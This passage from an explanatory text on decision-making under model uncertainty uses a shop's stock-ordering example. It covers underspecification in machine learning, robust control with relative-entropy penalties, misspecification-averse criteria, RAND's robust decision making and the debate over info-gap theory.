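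The theorem applies only to very small shifts. With a tolerance of 0.02, or two percentage points of classification error, the shop's average temperature can rise by at most 0.05 °C. The theorem also doesn't guarantee absolute accuracy, because a model can stay close to the best one while both get worse.

A companion result shows that if K of the n records change, every model within ε of the best stays within ε + 2K/n. When Hsu and colleagues altered 6% of the records in four datasets and enlarged the tolerance by 2K/n, more than 80% of the trees stayed in the set.

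Neither result helps if customers start to behave differently. Suppose a rival shop opens across the street and takes a fifth of the customers. Average demand at 35 °C falls from 160 to 128, below every prediction in the ε = 20 set. The shop can drop its older records, but then it has less data and needs a larger tolerance. If it has some idea how large the change might be, it can also add a fixed margin for change, as Epstein and Schneider's investor does.

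Sometimes the decision itself makes conditions differ from those in the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. If a clinic used the network to screen patients before a doctor saw them, there would be no ink. The shop could create a similar problem by recording sales instead of demand. If it ordered 146 units for every hot day, it would never record hot-day sales above 146. Lines fitted to those records would underestimate demand, and the shop would order even less.

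### Models that tie in testing and diverge in use

D'Amour and colleagues studied a failure that can occur even when a good model is available. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If those models behave differently on data from other sources, the analyst cannot use held-out performance to choose among them.

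One of their examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. For example, D = 1 with β = 1.2 and D = 20 with β = 0.25 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 48% in the second. A near-optimal set works well here because it contains both versions, and a hospital planner would see how much their peaks differ.

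The results for image recognition are less encouraging. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would do better on the pixelated ones.

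But average accuracy on the pixelated images was only 19.7%. All 50 networks had lost most of their accuracy, and the differences between them were small by comparison. Planning for the worst of the 50 would have protected a user against an unlucky seed, but not against the larger loss that all 50 shared.

The networks disagreed more often on unfamiliar images, which gave some warning. On a separate collection of images showing everyday objects in unusual settings, two networks disagreed on an average of 51% of the images, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Disagreement is a good reason to be careful, but agreement is weaker evidence of safety because all the networks may make the same mistake.

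Later studies found the same pattern in other systems. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 policies to drive a simulated taxi that must finish five jobs before it runs out of fuel. They checked every situation each policy could reach and found that 82 of the policies behaved identically. They then gave five of these 82 longer tasks. With seven jobs, the five policies' probabilities of success ranged from 0 to 100%. With nine jobs, all five always failed, although a perfect policy would always have succeeded.

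A majority vote among the five policies worked for seven jobs but not for eight. Gross and colleagues also considered every action that at least one of the five would take, and by combining these actions they could finish even ten jobs every time. The five policies therefore included the actions that a good policy needed, but finding the right combination required an exact model of the new task.

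In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one speech recognition model six times from the same starting weights with different random seeds. The six versions' word error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The version that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on Common Voice. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that such variation between seeds means more evidence is needed to call one medical-imaging model better than another.

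More data did not always help. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training data from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech, the error gap between ethnic groups varied 37% more between seeds. Using 960 hours that included harder recordings reduced this effect but did not remove it. They could not tell whether the amount or the variety of the data made the difference.

However, across many datasets, models with higher held-out accuracy usually do better after a shift too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.86 between the two accuracies when they tested models on chest X-rays from a source outside the training data. But on a subset containing 77% of those X-rays, the correlation was −0.60. They had searched for a subset with a negative correlation, which makes finding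 one less surprising. Still, they tested it on models they hadn't used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. In a collection of sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only about 6% of the images.

The overall correlation is useful for rejecting poor models, but it does not determine which of several tied models to choose. This is because it comes from comparing weak models with strong ones, and the models in a near-optimal set hardly differ in held-out accuracy.

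In some cases, the best-fitting models are the wrong ones to choose from. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images with many wrong labels and a misleading link between region and label. Among networks that had memorised every label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. Among networks that had not fitted the labels perfectly, for example because training stopped early, the two accuracies still tended to rise together. In a simpler simulation with wrong labels, adding more data improved accuracy on familiar data and reduced it on new data. A set limited to models with near-zero training loss would include the networks that memorised the wrong labels and exclude many whose training stopped early.

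### Letting an adversary distort the model

The shop can guard against errors it hasn't thought of by imagining an adversary who changes its model's probabilities. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, studied economies in which people and policymakers know that their models are approximations. In their robust control, which uses such an adversary, a decision with utility u has the score

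minimum over p of [ expected u under p + λ × R(p‖q) ]

- q is the reference model, the decision-maker's best description of the outcomes.
- p is the distorted distribution, which the adversary picks to hurt the decision.
- R(p‖q) is the relative entropy, another name for the KL divergence. It equals Σ p log(p/q).
- λ is the price of distortion. With a low λ, even large distortions cost the adversary little, so the decision-maker acts more cautiously.

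The adversary's best choice is to multiply each outcome's probability under q by e^(−u/λ) and rescale the results to sum to 1. Call this distribution p*, and let Z be the expected value of e^(−u/λ) under q. The expression in brackets then equals λ × R(p‖p*) − λ log Z. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero at p = p*, so the score is −λ log Z, which the shop can compute from the reference model alone.

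In a simple case of outcome noise, demand tomorrow is equally likely to be 140 or 180 if the fitted line is right. An order of x units, with x between 140 and 180, earns 560 − x if demand is 140 and 3x if it is 180. Each extra unit is equally likely to gain 3 or lose 1, so a shop that trusted the model would order 180.

The adversary makes the quiet day more likely. As the order grows, a quiet day becomes more damaging and the adversary raises its probability further. Once that probability reaches 75%, another unit is no longer worth ordering. The best order is therefore

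140 + λ × log(3)/4

up to a maximum of 180. With λ = 100, it is 167.5.

The adversary can lower demand without specifying a cause, so the same distortion covers heat that keeps people at home, a rival shop or a road closure. But it can't assign probability to an outcome that the reference model rules out, because the relative entropy would then be infinite. In this example, that excludes a demand of 120. With normal noise, every demand is possible, and lowering the average from 160 to 140 adds 0.5λ to the score.

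### Distorting a whole set of models

Robust control starts from one reference model, but the shop has many lines that fit. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend it to a set Q of what they call structured models, which have some scientific or other substantive justification. They assume that all of these may be wrong, and give a decision the score

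minimum over p of [ expected u under p + minimum over q in Q of c(p, q) ]

Here c(p, q) is a measure of how far p is from q, so the penalty depends on the distance from p to the nearest model in Q. A distribution p outside Q needs no justification of its own, since it only stands for a way in which the structured models could be wrong. If c is λ times the relative entropy, the score becomes

minimum over q in Q of [ −λ × log(expected value of e^(−u/λ) under q) ]

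The shop can use its near-optimal lines as Q, computing the robust-control score for each line and taking the lowest score. Higher demand never reduces its profit, so the line with the lowest prediction always gives the lowest score. That line predicts 145.86 units, so demand with the simple noise is either 125.86 or 165.86.

| λ | Probability of a quiet day after distortion | Order using the fitted line | Order using all lines with ε = 20 |
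|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no distortion) | 50% | 180 | 165.9 |
| 200 | 69% | 180 | 165.9 |
| 100 | 75% | 167.5 | 153.3 |
| 50 | 75% | 153.7 | 139.6 |
| 10 | 75% | 142.7 | 128.6 |

Uncertainty about which line is right lowers the order by 14 units in every row, and the possibility that all of the lines are wrong lowers it further as λ falls.

With an infinite λ, the criterion becomes the ordinary worst-case rule over Q. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call this attitude misspecification neutral. They prove that only this version of their criterion always ranks one option at least as high as another when every model gives the first at least as high an expected utility. A shop that fears misspecification more may not do so. With λ = 50, it orders 139.6 units even though every line in the set gives a higher expected profit for 160. With relative entropy as the penalty, the shop would still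 be at least as willing to bet on one event as on another whenever every model gives the first at least as high a probability.

They also show that replacing relative entropy with a quadratic distance gives a score close to the familiar mean-variance formula. For decisions whose results don't vary too much, the score is the lowest value over Q of expected utility minus variance/(2λ). The variance term lowers the score of a decision with variable results, even if its average looks good under every model.

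This extra protection remains as the shop collects data. Suppose demand levels off at 30 °C and the shop has recorded 2,000 days, so that its lowest line predicts 155.7 units at 35 °C. Demand at that temperature is equally likely to be 120 or 160. The best order would be 160, with an average profit of 400. The worst-case rule over the lines gives an order of 175.7 and an average profit of 384. With λ = 100, the order is 163.2 and the average profit is 397. Lowering λ to 50 reduces the order to 149.4 and the average profit to 389, so the additional caution lowers profit.

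The shop therefore still has to choose λ. Hansen and Sargent's *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* proposes using detection error probabilities to keep the amount of protection plausible. This method works best when the records resemble the case at hand. A shop that has never traded at 35 °C can't use its records to find out how wrong its lines might be at that temperature.

### Testing a plan against many futures

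Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for problems of deep uncertainty, where the people deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, the models, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. The analysts start with a plan and look for ways it could fail, instead of starting with a set of models and computing the best decision.

1. Propose one or more strategies, often beginning with the current plan.
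2. Simulate each strategy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. Find the conditions that separate the futures in which a strategy fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. Revise the strategy to deal with those conditions, and repeat.

In the third step, a program searches for simple ranges of the assumptions that contain most of the failures. Analysts judge these ranges by their coverage (the share of all failures that fall within them) and their density (the share of futures within them that are failures). Wider ranges usually improve coverage and reduce density.

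Suppose the shop plans to order 160 units, wants a profit of at least 420 and again ignores outcome noise. The plan fails if average demand at 35 °C is below 145, which happens if demand levels off at a temperature below 31.25 °C or if a rival takes more than 9.4% of customers. It can also fail if both happen to a smaller degree. The owner can now ask whether a rival is likely to open nearby, which is a more meaningful question for a shopkeeper than what value ε should have.

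The owner can also change the plan. If the supplier delivers extra units at noon for 1.5 each, the shop can order 140 in the morning and buy more only if enough customers come. It then meets the target whenever demand is at least 140, and earns 470 if demand is 160. The revised plan still meets the target if demand levels off at 30 °C or the shop loses 12.5% of its customers.

David Groves, Lempert and colleagues applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California. The agency's long-term plan combined groundwater, imported water and more recycling. Simulations showed that the plan was vulnerable when three conditions coincided: the climate became much drier, imported supplies fell more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater basin. The analysts then tested extra measures, including greater efficiency and capturing more stormwater.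 They also tested plans under which the agency would monitor its supplies and add measures only if supplies fell short. These adaptive plans failed in far fewer futures than the original fixed plan.

If the agency had applied a worst-case cost rule to the same futures, the most extreme drought the analysts included could have determined the investment, however unlikely the agency thought it was. The regret rule would also have depended on extreme futures, though it would have counted the cost of unnecessary projects. With robust decision making, the agency instead learned when its plan would fail and could judge whether those conditions were likely enough to justify the expense.

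Robust decision making overlaps with the worst-case rules, since analysts often measure each strategy's regret in every future. The worst-case rules are easier to apply because they produce a single decision, whereas robust decision making can end with several defensible plans and a disagreement about which risks matter. Robust decision making is more useful when the options can still change. For example, a min-max calculation would have found the noon delivery only if someone had listed it as an option at the start.

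Analysts who simulate many futures still have to imagine what could go wrong. If none of those futures includes a rival shop, the simulations can't reveal that danger. The share of futures in which a plan fails is also not its probability of failure, because the analysts chose which futures to run.

### Info-gap theory and the objection to it

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts with a best estimate and a family of sets around it. A number α, called the horizon of uncertainty, gives the size of each set. A decision's robustness is

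the largest α for which its result is acceptable everywhere in the set of size α

and the theory recommends the decision with the greatest robustness. The reversed problem has the same form, with the fitted model as the estimate and ε in place of α.

Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in operations research, has argued that info-gap decision theory is a poor method for severe uncertainty. If the estimate may be badly wrong, how well a decision performs near the estimate is weak evidence of how well it performs elsewhere. He also argues that info-gap robustness is a form of worst-case analysis that mathematicians already knew as the radius of stability.

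The shop can run into this problem. Suppose it needs a profit of 420 and an insurer offers a policy with a premium of 15. If demand is below 130, the insurer pays enough to bring the day's profit to 430 after the premium. The shop can order 140 units without insurance or 145 with it.

| Average demand at 35 °C | Order of 140, no insurance | Order of 145, insured |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | Meets the target | Meets the target |
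| 142 | Meets the target | Fails |
| 135 | Fails | Fails |
| 120 | Fails | Meets the target |
| 80 | Fails | Meets the target |

The insured order fails only when demand is between 130 and 145, while the uninsured one fails whenever demand is below 140. But the insured order's nearest failure is 15 units from the estimate of 160, and the uninsured order's is 20 units away, so the uninsured order ranks higher under info-gap theory. That ranking makes sense if the estimate is roughly right, but insurance looks much better if demand could be anywhere from 60 to 180.

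Defenders of info-gap theory reply that α has no upper limit, so the analysis isn't confined to a small neighbourhood of the estimate. This doesn't answer the objection, because a decision's score depends only on the failure nearest the estimate, however large the sets grow. Defenders also say that the estimate is the best information available, and that a user who doubts it can repeat the analysis from other estimates. Repeating the analysis does help, though the user then has to choose which estimates to try, much as in robust decision making.

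The objection is weaker against sets based on training loss, because they exclude only models that fit the records poorly. Suppose again that every hot day in the records fell on a weekend. A model in which only weekends matter predicts 100 units for a hot Tuesday, 60 below the heat model's 160, but fits the records equally well. A loss-based set therefore includes it at any tolerance, while an info-gap set based on distance from the forecast includes it only once α reaches 60. If a model far from the forecast fits the records poorly, it is reasonable to leave it out as long as the shop expects the same conditions to continue.

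The objection applies in full to models outside the hypothesis class and to changes since the shop collected its data. An order of 140 units meets the target of 420 up to ε = 40, but that figure doesn't measure how likely the order is to meet the target after a rival opens. The old records can still support a forecast of 160 on the day demand falls to 128, and a thousand more of them would only make the shop more confident in that forecast.
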